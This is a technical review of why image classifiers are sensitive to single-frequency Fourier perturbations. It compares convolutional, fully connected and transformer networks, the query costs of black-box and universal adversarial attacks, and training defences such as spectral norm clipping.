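Sensitivity to certain frequencies may instead come from the training images. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, and much less on where the pair lies. If it depended only on distance and direction, and the edges of the image wrapped around, the matrix of pixel correlations would be doubly block circulant, with waves as its eigenvectors. Waves are therefore natural directions for photographs as well as for convolution. If certain frequencies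 help to distinguish the classes, any network that learns to use them may become sensitive to them. If this explanation is right, networks without convolution should also have sensitive frequencies, provided that they learn the task equally well, and the frequencies should change with the dataset and the training method.

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues combined the two ideas by proposing that gradient descent leads networks with short convolutional filters to learn high-frequency features, if the dataset contains useful ones. If so, high frequencies should matter more in ordinary convolutional networks than in networks without convolution or with filters as wide as the image.

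### The fully connected comparison

Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on each of their five small datasets, and made sensitivity maps by the same method as before. In most cases the maps lacked the sensitive spots found for the convolutional networks, and the fully connected networks were more robust to single-frequency perturbations. They took this difference as support for their linear analysis, and suggested that changing the architecture might protect against universal perturbations, for instance by combining networks that are sensitive to different frequencies.

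A fully connected network is a good control in one respect, because nothing in its design marks two pixels as neighbours or favours waves over other patterns. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, the network could learn the task exactly as well, with its first-layer weights in a different order. Any preference it has for particular frequencies must therefore come from the images.

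But this network differed from most of the others in more than its lack of convolution. It had only two hidden layers, and Tsuzuku and Sato trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 200 for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. It was probably also much less accurate. Tsuzuku and Sato do not report its accuracy, but when Ortega Caro and colleagues tested fully connected networks with ReLUs on CIFAR-10, they reached about 52%, compared with 92% for a ResNet18. A network with 52% accuracy may rely on broad areas of colour rather than fine detail, so stripes would disrupt its predictions less. But low accuracy could also make a network easier to fool, since uncertain predictions are easier to change.

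LeNet is a closer comparison to the fully connected network because it is also shallow, and Tsuzuku and Sato trained it for the same 50 epochs with the same learning rates. The wave still changed 63.3% of LeNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, while noise changed 5.0%. The effect therefore requires neither depth nor long training. A lack of capacity is also unlikely to explain the fully connected network's resistance, because it has about 4.1 million weights on CIFAR images, many more than LeNet.

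A network can be easy to fool even if its map shows no sensitive spots. Suppose a layer triples one pattern, an equal mixture of 100 waves, and erases everything perpendicular to it. Each of the 100 waves alone comes out at 3/√100, or 0.3 times its original size, so a map of single waves would not reveal the sensitive pattern. In a single-channel convolutional layer with a stride of 1, such a map would reveal the worst direction, because at least one wave is always amplified as much as any pattern can be. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked their fully connected networks with projected gradient descent, which adjusts a perturbation to each image over many steps, and fooled them on 100% of images. The fully connected comparison therefore supports the claim that convolution aligns sensitive directions with waves, but gives much weaker support to the claim that networks without convolution are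 harder to fool.

Universal perturbations optimised pixel by pixel do not distinguish between the explanations either. Tsuzuku and Sato examined six that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published, and found that they were strongest at roughly the same frequencies as the sensitive areas of the ImageNet maps. All six came from convolutional networks trained on photographs, so both explanations predict this match.

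### One network, several kinds of training

The clearest evidence that training is responsible comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, in which Yin and colleagues changed the training but kept the network design fixed. They trained one WideResNet normally on CIFAR-10. They trained a second on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a third, they used adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify images perturbed during training to fool it. They then tested all three networks with single waves of ℓ2 norm 4 on 1,000 images.

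Compared with normal training, both alternatives greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the lowest. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noise of up to 0.4 showed the same pattern when tested on the whole validation set with waves of norm 15.7. AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image transformations, produced the largest robust area around the lowest frequencies.

Some of the apparent loss at low frequencies may reflect lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 3.7% of clean images after normal training, 6.3% after training with noise and 12.8% after adversarial training. An error map of the adversarially trained network would therefore show higher error rates at the lowest frequencies even if the waves there caused no additional errors.

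Yin and colleagues also tested band-limited noise, which mixes many waves at once. They filtered random noise to keep only a square of frequencies and gave it an ℓ2 norm of 8 in each channel. With a square three frequencies wide around the lowest, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the noise-trained one. On clean images, the three networks had error rates of 3.7%, 12.8% and 6.3%, respectively. The normally trained network's clean error rate was already only 29% of the adversarially trained network's, so clean errors alone could explain that gap. But it was 59% of the noise-trained network's, so clean errors cannot fully explain the second gap, and noise training did make the network more sensitive to this kind of coarse noise.

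Training can also reduce sensitivity at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, which are mostly low, and it became more robust to low-frequency waves. However, its accuracy on images with the most severe simulated fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A network can therefore tolerate single waves at certain frequencies and still fail on other changes at the same frequencies.

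Krishnamachari and colleagues intervened more deliberately, adding a penalty to the training error that discouraged sensitivity outside a chosen frequency band. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with single waves at every frequency. The networks were most sensitive to waves in the band they had been trained to favour, whether low or middle frequencies. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50's fell from 94.9% to 87.1% when it was trained to favour low frequencies, and to 90.6% when it was trained to favour middle ones.

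The low-frequency network had also learned to classify from coarse content. When Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only the coarsest waves in the test images, up to about five cycles across, its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 18.6% for the normally trained network. Networks with the same design can therefore rely on very different frequencies.

The dataset has a similar influence. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, so a network can use the same filter sizes and strides on both. Yet in Krishnamachari and colleagues' wave tests, normally trained networks made the most errors at medium to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to medium frequencies on SVHN.

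CIFAR-10 photographs, like most others, are strongest at low frequencies, but perturbations at these frequencies disturb a normally trained CIFAR-10 network least. Sensitivity may depend instead on how useful each frequency is for identifying the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images. Networks reached 50% accuracy using high-frequency detail that people could barely see, and over 30% using images blurred into blobs of colour. High frequencies are therefore weak but informative, so amplifying them should help a network classify images.

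### How architecture and training can both matter

The two explanations are compatible, because convolution can fix the waves as the available directions while training sets their gains.

A small calculation shows how noise during training can change the gains. Let a linear model predict a label from the strengths of many waves, and suppose that these strengths are uncorrelated and average zero. For one wave, let S be the variance of its strength across the images, c its covariance with the label, and w the weight that the model gives it. The weight with the smallest average squared error is c/S. Noise of variance σ² in every direction adds σ²w² to that error, so the best weight becomes

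w = c/(S + σ²).

Training with noise multiplies the weight by S/(S + σ²). With σ² = 1, this factor is 0.91 for a strong wave with S = 10 and 0.09 for a weak one with S = 0.1. In photographs the strong waves are the coarse ones, so noise training removes most of the sensitivity to fine waves and leaves sensitivity to coarse waves nearly unchanged. This agrees with the main result of Yin and colleagues. The formula does not account for the extra sensitivity at the lowest frequencies, which they attribute to a greater reliance on low-frequency information.

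The calculation does not involve convolution. A fully connected linear model would behave the same way if the waves in its training images were uncorrelated. The noise experiments therefore show that training can set the gains, but not that a network needs convolution to become sensitive to waves.

Convolution may matter more for how quickly a network learns to use fine waves. In the same linear model without noise, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance between a weight and its best value by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01, the weight of the strong wave has almost reached its final value after 1,000 steps, but the weight of the weak wave still has 37% of its initial distance left. A fully connected network may therefore learn fine patterns late or not at all. A small convolutional filter cannot set its gains for different frequencies independently, so whatever it learns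 from strong coarse waves also changes its response to weak fine ones. This could be one reason fully connected and convolutional networks have different sensitivities after training on the same images.

### What convolution favours during training

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested a related idea, based on earlier theory about which solution gradient descent reaches in a linear network when several fit the training data. According to that theory, gradient descent in a fully connected network tends towards the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. In a convolutional network with L layers and filters as wide as the image, it tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of |w|^(2/L), where each w is the network's overall weight on one frequency.

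The second rule favours solutions with few frequencies. With L = 4, the exponent is 1/2, so a solution with a single weight of 2 has a sum of √2, about 1.41, while one with four weights of 1 has a sum of 4. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 2, so they rank equally under the rule for fully connected networks.

Ordinary networks have short filters. The Fourier uncertainty principle states that a pattern confined to a small area must spread over many frequencies, so these filters cannot respond to just a few. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue from this that the learned features shift towards high frequencies. However, the principle alone does not require the spread to favour high frequencies. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 has only three weights, but it removes the highest frequency completely.

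Their experiments give better support. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image. Each class had its own fixed pattern, limited to a band of frequencies, which a network could use to identify the class. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without such patterns, comparable linear networks reached 35% to 41%.

| Type of layer | Low frequencies | Medium frequencies | High frequencies |
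|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, short filters | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Convolution, filters as wide as the image | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

A locally connected layer processes small patches, as a convolutional layer does, but has separate weights for every position. It made little use of the high-frequency patterns, so the bias requires both small patches and the same weights at every position. This experiment separates convolution from depth much better than the fully connected comparison of Tsuzuku and Sato, although it measures what networks learn, not how waves change their predictions.

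Ortega Caro and colleagues also computed attacks on individual images and measured their frequencies. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks on networks with short filters contained more high-frequency energy than attacks on the other network types. They found no difference between the types on MNIST, which they attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. This explanation would also fit the weak effect of single waves on three of Tsuzuku and Sato's four convolutional MNIST networks.

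However, the attacks did not concentrate on a few waves. For perturbations with equal ℓ2 norms, the sum of the absolute strengths at all frequencies is larger when the perturbation is spread over more waves. In linear networks with three hidden layers, this sum averaged 265 with full-width filters, 504 with fully connected layers and 550 with short filters, and the ℓ2 norms were 17, 21 and 21. The attacks were thus at least as spread out against ordinary short filters as against fully connected layers. The results support a preference for high frequencies in convolutional networks, but they do not show that a single wave is close to the best attack.

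### Preferences that exist before training

Architecture can also favour some directions before training. In the experiments with artificial data in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, convolutional networks learned some waves so poorly that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did better than DenseNet. The paper then predicts each design's preferred directions by drawing many sets of random initial weights, computing the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input for each set, and finding the directions in which these gradients vary most.

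The preferences also affected learning on real photographs. The researchers swapped the content along each network's most and least preferred directions in CIFAR-10 images. This change of coordinates loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images was much lower than with the original photographs.

So the roles of architecture and training are harder to separate than the single-layer algebra suggests, because the architecture both provides the directions and makes some of them easier to learn.

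The preferred directions were not always single waves either. For ResNet-18, they looked like combs in wave coordinates, with many separate spikes. Strides are a plausible cause because they merge evenly spaced frequencies. The combs fit the broader structural explanation, in which the most sensitive direction is a combination of waves, but they fit the narrower claim about single waves less well.

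### Vision transformers

A vision transformer is a useful test case because it has no ordinary stack of convolutions. But its first layer cuts the image into patches and multiplies each by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. With patches 16 pixels wide, one of the patterns this layer amplifies most is a 16-pixel tile repeated over the whole image. Training determines what the tile contains, which could be a sinusoid, though the architecture does not require one.

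*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) tested single waves on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks: ViT L-16, a transformer with 305 million weights; BiT, a convolutional network with 388 million; and a standard ResNet-50 with about 26 million. The paper reports percentiles of the error rates over all frequencies:

| Percentile | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 21.8 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
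| 50th | 40.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 58.9 | 23.0 | 13.1 |
| 95th | 63.6 | 24.9 | 15.1 |

The values in the table cannot be ordinary error rates for the top prediction, or at least not on comparable images, because ViT L-16 misclassified 17% of unmodified images in another experiment in the same paper, also with 1,000 ImageNet images. That is more than any of its values in the table. The differences within each column are more informative than the values themselves. From the 10th to the 95th percentile, the rate rises by 41.8 points for ResNet-50, 11.0 for BiT and 8.4 for ViT L-16.

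By this measure, the two convolutional networks differ from each other much more than BiT differs from the transformer. A convolutional network therefore need not be highly sensitive to waves of this strength. The paper names extra training data and greater width as possible reasons why BiT and the transformer are robust. The experiment changes training data, size and architecture together, so it cannot separate their effects.

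*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* showed that a transformer can also be sensitive to waves. Together, the two papers suggest that ordinary convolution is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a network fragile.

Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of about 80%, and stopped training a ResNet18 at a similar accuracy for comparison. Attacks on individual images contained more low-frequency energy for all three transformers than for the ResNet18. When they gave every patch position its own first-layer weights, the energy moved to still lower frequencies. The attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every one of these transformers.

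Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients on ImageNet and found a different tendency. A transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of ResNet18 and BiT tapered off at high frequencies. The two studies used different image sizes and training data, and the other study measured finished attacks, whereas gradients measure the effect of extremely small changes. The gradient measure also gives only each frequency band's share of a network's total sensitivity, so a network with a large share at high frequencies could still withstand a high-frequency wave if its total sensitivity were low.

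None of these experiments includes MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to image patches, or ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that uses many features from transformers. Nor do any include CLIP's image encoders, which are trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP would be particularly useful because it has both convolutional and transformer encoders. Single-wave tests on encoders of similar size and accuracy, trained on the same pictures, would come much closer to isolating the effect of convolution than the comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT L-16.

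## What the attacker must know, and how other universal attacks compare

An attacker using stripes to fool a particular classifier must choose their frequency, and an arbitrary choice usually does much less damage than the best one. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Kanai and colleagues, waves of 10/255 lowered accuracy by 27 points on average and by 82 at the most damaging frequency. The attack's practical value therefore depends on how hard it is to find a good frequency. Three groups have called it a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs no access to the network's inner workings, but they make different claims about what the attacker does need.

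### Three claims about access

Tsuzuku and Sato claim that access to the classifier's predicted labels is enough. The attacker sends the classifier an image and a striped copy, notes whether the two labels differ, and repeats the test with other images and frequencies. The attacker needs no weights, class scores or training data, but does need images of the kind the classifier normally receives, because the aim is to find the frequency with the highest fool ratio on such images. The images don't need true labels, since the fool ratio is just the share of images whose predicted label changes.

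In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues call the waves "single query" attacks because certain waves with an ℓ2 norm of 24 brought accuracy below 10% in ImageNet tests. They add that an attacker with more queries could use weaker waves. The single query covers only delivering the striped image, not choosing the wave, and the phrase "certain waves" implies that the choice still mattered at this strength. The claim is better supported at a norm of 40, where a large area of low frequencies produced error rates of at least 95%. An attacker who knew only that could pick a wave from the area without testing it.

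At that norm the stripes probably have an amplitude of 64/255 and are easy to see. Yin and colleagues accept this because they assume the attacker may change an image visibly as long as people can still recognise its content. They contrast their single query with the thousands that other methods need, but those methods look for small perturbations, so the attacks they compare differ greatly in strength.

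Kanai and colleagues go furthest, writing that the attack uses only the information that the target is a convolutional network. They consider it more practical than attacks that need many queries. An attacker with no other information would have to pick a frequency blindly, and could expect something like the average accuracy loss of 27 points on CIFAR-10. But when Kanai and colleagues compared networks trained with different strengths of a weight penalty, they retuned the frequency for each network to minimise its accuracy, which takes many queries and the true labels. This is the right way to test a defence, which should withstand the worst frequency, but the results overstate what a blind attacker can do.

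All three claims assume the attacker controls the pixels that reach the network, but many classifiers first shrink and crop an uploaded photograph. Shrinking leaves the number of cycles across the image unchanged, as long as the wave isn't too fine for the smaller grid. Cropping to the central seven eighths turns 8 cycles into 7. An attacker who searches by querying the classifier accounts for these steps automatically, because the test images go through them too.

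### What the search costs

A wave and its mirror-image partner produce the same stripes, so an image N pixels wide, with N even, has N²/2 + 2 distinct frequencies, counting the uniform shift. That makes 514 for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 25,090 for a 224-pixel ImageNet image. If the attacker uses the same 128 images throughout, the search takes 128 queries for the clean images and another 128 for each frequency, or 65,920 for CIFAR-10 and about 3.2 million for ImageNet. At ten queries a second, the CIFAR-10 search takes less than two hours and the ImageNet search almost four days.

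The procedure that Tsuzuku and Sato used for their maps would need about four times as many queries with batches of this size. It tests nearly every set of stripes at two phases and draws new images each time, which need their own clean predictions. Researchers who own the network can easily run this many queries, but the operator of an online classifier might charge for three million requests or become suspicious of them. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about black-box attacks in general.

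A more efficient search is probably possible, because convolutional networks respond similarly to similar frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato point out that this smoothness suits Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. They suggest the attack would then need few queries, but report no experiments with this method.

An attacker could use far fewer queries by searching a coarse grid. Testing every eighth frequency in each direction on a 224-pixel image leaves 394 distinct frequencies, which takes about 12,600 queries at 32 images each. With so few images, a fool ratio of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, so the attacker might retest the ten best frequencies with 500 images each. The whole search would take under 20,000 queries, less than 1% of the number needed for an exhaustive search. It could still miss a narrow peak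 between grid points. Small filters rule out such peaks in a single layer, but depth and strides make them possible in a whole network.

The attacker searches only once, because the same wave can then be used on every image. Among the attacks on individual ImageNet images that Co and colleagues cite in 2018, the one that needed the fewest queries averaged 1,000 per image and succeeded on 92.9% of images. At that rate, an exhaustive search for a wave takes as many queries as attacking 3,200 images one by one, and the coarse search takes as many as attacking 18. However, the wave will fail on more images than the individual attack does.

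### One frequency for four networks

Tsuzuku and Sato chose their ImageNet wave from the averaged sensitivity maps of four networks and then measured its fool ratio on the same four. The test shows that one pattern can work against four designs, but not how well it would work against a fifth, because each target's map made up a quarter of the average used to choose the frequency. They could have tested this without further training by choosing the frequency from three maps and measuring the fool ratio on the fourth network. All four networks were also trained on the same image collection, with the same batch size and number of epochs, so they may resemble one another more than networks from different organisations do.

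Tsuzuku and Sato emphasise another advantage, that the attacker does not have to train a local network, but this depends on how the attacker chooses the frequency. It is true of an attacker who searches by querying the target. A query-free attacker needs another way to choose, and the obvious one is to use a local network. Avoiding both queries and a local network means guessing the frequency or using one that somebody else has published.

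### Universal perturbations made for other networks

Tsuzuku and Sato compared their wave with six universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already published. For each of their four networks, they report the most successful of the six. At 10/255, the best one changed 45.5% of predictions for GoogLeNet, 49.7% for ResNet-50, 56.0% for DenseNet-121 and 64.8% for VGG16. The average is 54%, compared with 40% for the smooth wave and 44% for its signed version. Tsuzuku and Sato call the results comparable. That description fits the signed wave on GoogLeNet (44.1%) much better than it fits either wave on DenseNet-121.

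These figures understate how well the optimised patterns work against the networks they were made for, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7%. Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own networks and added normalisation layers to GoogLeNet and VGG16, so they tested every optimised pattern on a network with different weights from the one it was made for, even when the design had the same name. They did not test the optimised patterns at 20/255 because they thought that simply doubling a pattern made for 10/255 could give their own method an unfair advantage.

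The two kinds of pattern also require different access. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed a network's weights and thousands of training images, but their patterns can then be used on another target with no queries except those needed to pick the best of six. In Co and colleagues' terms, this is a grey-box attack, in which the attacker can build a substitute network and has data similar to the target's. A black-box attacker has neither and can only query the target. The comparison is therefore between a black-box attack adapted to its targets through queries and a grey-box attack whose patterns were computed on other networks.

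### Procedural noise

An attacker can make some patterns without a substitute network or any queries. Computer graphics has long used procedural noise, formulas that generate textures such as wood or marble from random numbers and a few settings. Co and colleagues noticed that published universal perturbations looked like these textures, and tried the textures as perturbations.

They used two kinds. For Perlin noise, the program assigns a random slope to each point of a coarse grid and interpolates between the points, which gives a gently varying surface S(x, y). It adds finer copies of the surface and then computes

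sin(2πφ S(x, y)),

where φ controls how closely the bands follow one another. If S were a flat ramp, the result would be a plane wave. Since S rises and falls, the stripes bend and change their spacing like contour lines on a map. In any small area the pattern is still close to a single wave.

Gabor noise is the sum of randomly placed copies of a Gabor kernel, a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. When the stripes in every copy have the same direction and spacing, the pattern's strength is concentrated around one frequency, and wider kernels concentrate it more tightly. If the kernels were infinitely wide, the copies would be shifted versions of one plane wave, which add up to another wave of the same frequency. The single Fourier attack is therefore a limiting case of Gabor noise.

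The follow-up paper *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) tested 1,000 random Gabor patterns, with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/256, on three pretrained networks. Each pattern was added to 5,000 ImageNet images. The median pattern changed 55.5% of VGG-19's predictions, 46.8% of ResNet-50's and 34.9% of Inception v3's. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size changed 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2%, respectively.

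These results are close to those of the single wave, although nobody had tuned the patterns. Linear interpolation between Tsuzuku and Sato's results at 10/255 and 20/255 gives about 45% for their wave on ResNet-50 and 55% on VGG16 at 12/255. The ResNet-50 comparison probably makes the Gabor patterns look stronger than they are, because the noise controls suggest that Co and colleagues' network was easier to disturb. Their noise moved every value by the full 12/255, so its ℓ2 norm was about the same as that of the 20/255 uniform noise that changed 16.1% of predictions by Tsuzuku and Sato's ResNet-50. On VGG, the two kinds of noise changed 21.0% and 19.7% of predictions, so the two VGG networks seem about equally easy to disturb.

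If random Gabor noise does as well as a chosen wave, the claim that an attacker need only know the type of network applies better to Gabor noise than to single waves. A Gabor pattern covers a band of frequencies, so it may be more likely to include some the network is sensitive to. The random settings also varied the band spacing less than a random choice among all possible frequencies would, which makes an ineffective pattern less likely.

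Co and colleagues also tested whether a pattern chosen for one network works on others. They took the ten patterns with the highest fool ratios on VGG-19, between 69.7% and 71.4%. The same ten changed between 50.7% and 53.4% of ResNet-50's predictions and between 37.9% and 39.4% of Inception v3's. They beat the median pattern by 14 to 16 percentage points on VGG-19, but by only 4 to 7 on ResNet-50 and 3 to 4.5 on Inception v3. An attacker who chose a single pattern using a local network might likewise lose most of the benefit of that choice on a new target.

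Images differ even more than networks in how easily they are fooled. A quarter of the images changed their VGG-19 label under at least 90% of the Gabor patterns, while another quarter did so under 18.4% or fewer. This is why an attack on an individual image can take so few attempts. An attacker who tries random patterns until the label changes needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the share of patterns that work on the image. For the median image, p is 60.2% on VGG-19, which means fewer than two attempts, and 19.8% on Inception v3, which means about five. But a quarter of the images have a p of 0.3% or less on Inception v3, so they need more than 300 attempts.

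In their 2018 paper, Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings and needed fewer than ten queries on average, not counting images on which the attack failed. They also report that a single pattern changed up to 90% of a network's predictions. This is the best result among several networks and many patterns, so we can infer little from it about a typical target. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) treats Perlin noise as the strongest earlier procedural attack and claims that its own procedural patterns do better.

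### Newer patterns from substitute networks

Most recent work on universal perturbations assumes that the attacker has a substitute network, which is realistic for ImageNet because anyone can download trained networks. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to adjust all 150,528 values of the perturbation, one for each number in a picture.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, do this without photographs. Their program begins with a random pattern and adds it to noise. It cuts out parts of the result, enlarges them, and rotates, rescales or shuffles them, so that they can stand in for photographs. It then changes the pattern to make the outputs of the convolutional layers as large as possible, and gives more weight to the cut-outs on which the pattern has had little effect so far. (Lee and colleagues did use ImageNet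 training images to choose the method's settings.)

The linear argument for single waves also concerns making a layer's output large, but with many layers, ReLUs and a limit on the ℓ∞ size, the best pattern can look quite different from a wave. Co and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets that computes the pattern that most disturbs a chosen hidden layer. For the first layers, these patterns resemble Gabor noise.

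*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses training images and tries to make the substitute network harder to fool. For each batch, it first adjusts the network's weights slightly so that it classifies the images more confidently, then adjusts the images so that they are easier to classify, and then changes the pattern to increase the error. The allowed adjustments grow during the optimisation. A pattern that still works under these conditions should depend less on the substitute's exact weights.

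They also reran the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with 10,000 images. Patterns made for other networks changed 31% to 37% of GoogLeNet's predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato's wave changed about as many on their GoogLeNet (34.6%), so a single wave with a tuned frequency can match a typical transferred pattern of the original kind. The 2025 methods are clearly stronger than both.

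*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search, which doesn't need gradients. The search keeps a population of 50 patterns, mixes the more successful ones and changes some of their values at random. It evaluates the patterns on 64 images at a time and stops after 64 generations, which takes about 205,000 classifications by GoogLeNet. That is far fewer than an exhaustive search over waves on ImageNet needs, and roughly ten times as many as the coarse search.

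Wang and colleagues report accuracy instead of fool ratios. Their pattern lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a transformer. The fool ratios must be at least as large as these drops of 29.2, 45.2 and 22.9 points. Wang and colleagues give the pattern's size as a mean squared change of less than 50, and a smooth wave with an amplitude of 10 steps has a mean squared change of 50. But their search allows each value to change by up to its standard deviation over the training images, which is typically more than 50 steps, so the pattern's ℓ∞ size may be several times that of the wave.

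The table shows the percentage of predictions changed. A range covers several substitute networks, never including the target itself.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Size | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gabor noise, median pattern | Nothing | 12/256 | – | 46.8 | 55.5 (VGG-19) | – |
| Smooth single wave | Labels from all four targets | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
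| Best of six published UAPs | Substitute's weights, training images, labels from the target | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Original UAP algorithm, run again in 2025 | Substitute's weights, 10,000 images | 10/255 | 31.1–36.6 | – | 39.2–64.6 | – |
| Dynamic maximin UAP, 2025 | Substitute's weights, 10,000 images | 10/255 | 54.0–63.5 | – | 68.2–95.5 | – |
| Data-free UAP, 2025 | Substitute's weights | 10/255 | 58.8–76.0 | 53.0–57.6 | 76.6–94.6 | 54.6–66.1 |
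| Evolutionary UAP, 2026 | GoogLeNet's outputs | Mean squared change below 50 | At least 29.2 (not transferred) | At least 45.2 | – | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The second and third are for networks that Tsuzuku and Sato trained themselves, while the others are for pretrained networks. The Gabor patterns are about 20% larger than those limited to 10/255. The highest values for VGG16 come from patterns made on VGG19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, so they are a poor guide to results on unrelated networks. Even so, the lowest GoogLeNet result from the two 2025 methods is more than one and a half times the single wave's result, and these differences can't easily explain a gap that large.

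The choice of substitute can matter as much as the method. A data-free pattern made on ResNet-152 changed 76.0% of GoogLeNet's predictions, while one made on VGG19 changed 58.8%. Substitutes without ordinary convolution also work to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues made patterns on four vision transformers and tested them on five convolutional networks, the patterns changed an average of 39.5% to 54.6% of predictions, depending on the transformer. So the two types of network share at least some weaknesses, although these experiments don't show whether those weaknesses involve particular frequencies.

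### Do these attacks use the same directions?

To test whether other attacks rely on the same weaknesses as single waves, Tsuzuku and Sato compared the attacks' spectra (how much of a perturbation lies at each frequency) with the sensitivity maps. They found that the six published universal perturbations and one-step gradient perturbations all matched the maps. The universal perturbations matched better than the controls, which were random noise and ImageNet photographs.

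The even spread that Yin and colleagues found for projected gradient descent against a normally trained network need not conflict with this. Their map for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network shows high sensitivity almost everywhere, so an even spread would match it too.

Yin and colleagues warn against reading too much into such spectra, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. Their network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so they expect an attack restricted to low frequencies would easily find errors there. Its spectrum would then contain only low frequencies, even though the network had not changed. They also averaged only over images the attack had caused the network to misclassify.

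Gradient attacks and sensitivity maps should look alike for another reason. To compute the gradient for the input, backpropagation passes the gradient at the first layer's output back through that layer's filters. This multiplies each frequency by the same gains as the forward pass, apart from a change of phase. A gradient perturbation therefore tends to be strong at the frequencies the first layer amplifies, whether or not those frequencies change the label.

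Spectra of this kind also omit phase. A single bright pixel has the same strength at every frequency, as random noise does on average, but the two look nothing alike. An optimised perturbation could have most of its strength at sensitive frequencies and still fool the network because of the shapes its waves combine to form. Lee and colleagues found signs of such shapes. DenseNet-121 classified one of their patterns, shown alone, as a safe, and parts of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine's "slot". A pattern that the network classifies as an object might change labels by competing with the object in the photograph.

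Scrambling the phases of an optimised perturbation, while keeping its strength at each frequency and its overall size, would test whether the spectrum alone explains its effect. The spectrum would be enough if the scrambled pattern changed as many predictions as the original, but if it changed far fewer, the arrangement of the waves would matter. Tsuzuku and Sato compared only the strengths, and by eye. Kanai and colleagues tried another approach, making a network less sensitive to single waves and checking whether attacks transferred from other networks also became weaker.

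## Training methods that reduce the sensitivity

According to the linear explanation, a network mislabels striped images because its convolutional layers amplify certain waves. If so, training it to amplify them less should make it more robust. If sensitivity to single waves also underlies other adversarial attacks, the same training should weaken those attacks too. Kanai and colleagues tested both predictions with two training methods, the spectral norm constraint (SNC) and their own Absum. They wrote that they knew of no earlier effective defence against the single Fourier attack.

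### Clipping the largest gain

SNC limits the gain of every convolutional layer. At intervals during training, the program calculates each layer's singular values at every frequency, lowers any that exceed the limit, and converts the result back into filter weights. Sedghi and colleagues had proposed this procedure to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

The filter (−1, 2, −1) on a row of eight pixels shows what happens with a limit of 2:

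| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gain | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clipped, then cut back to three weights | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.40 |

The clipped gains in the second row belong to a filter as wide as the image. Its weights are 1.40 at the centre, −0.5 on either side and smaller further out. Keeping only the middle three weights raises two gains slightly above the limit again, so one round of clipping is not enough.

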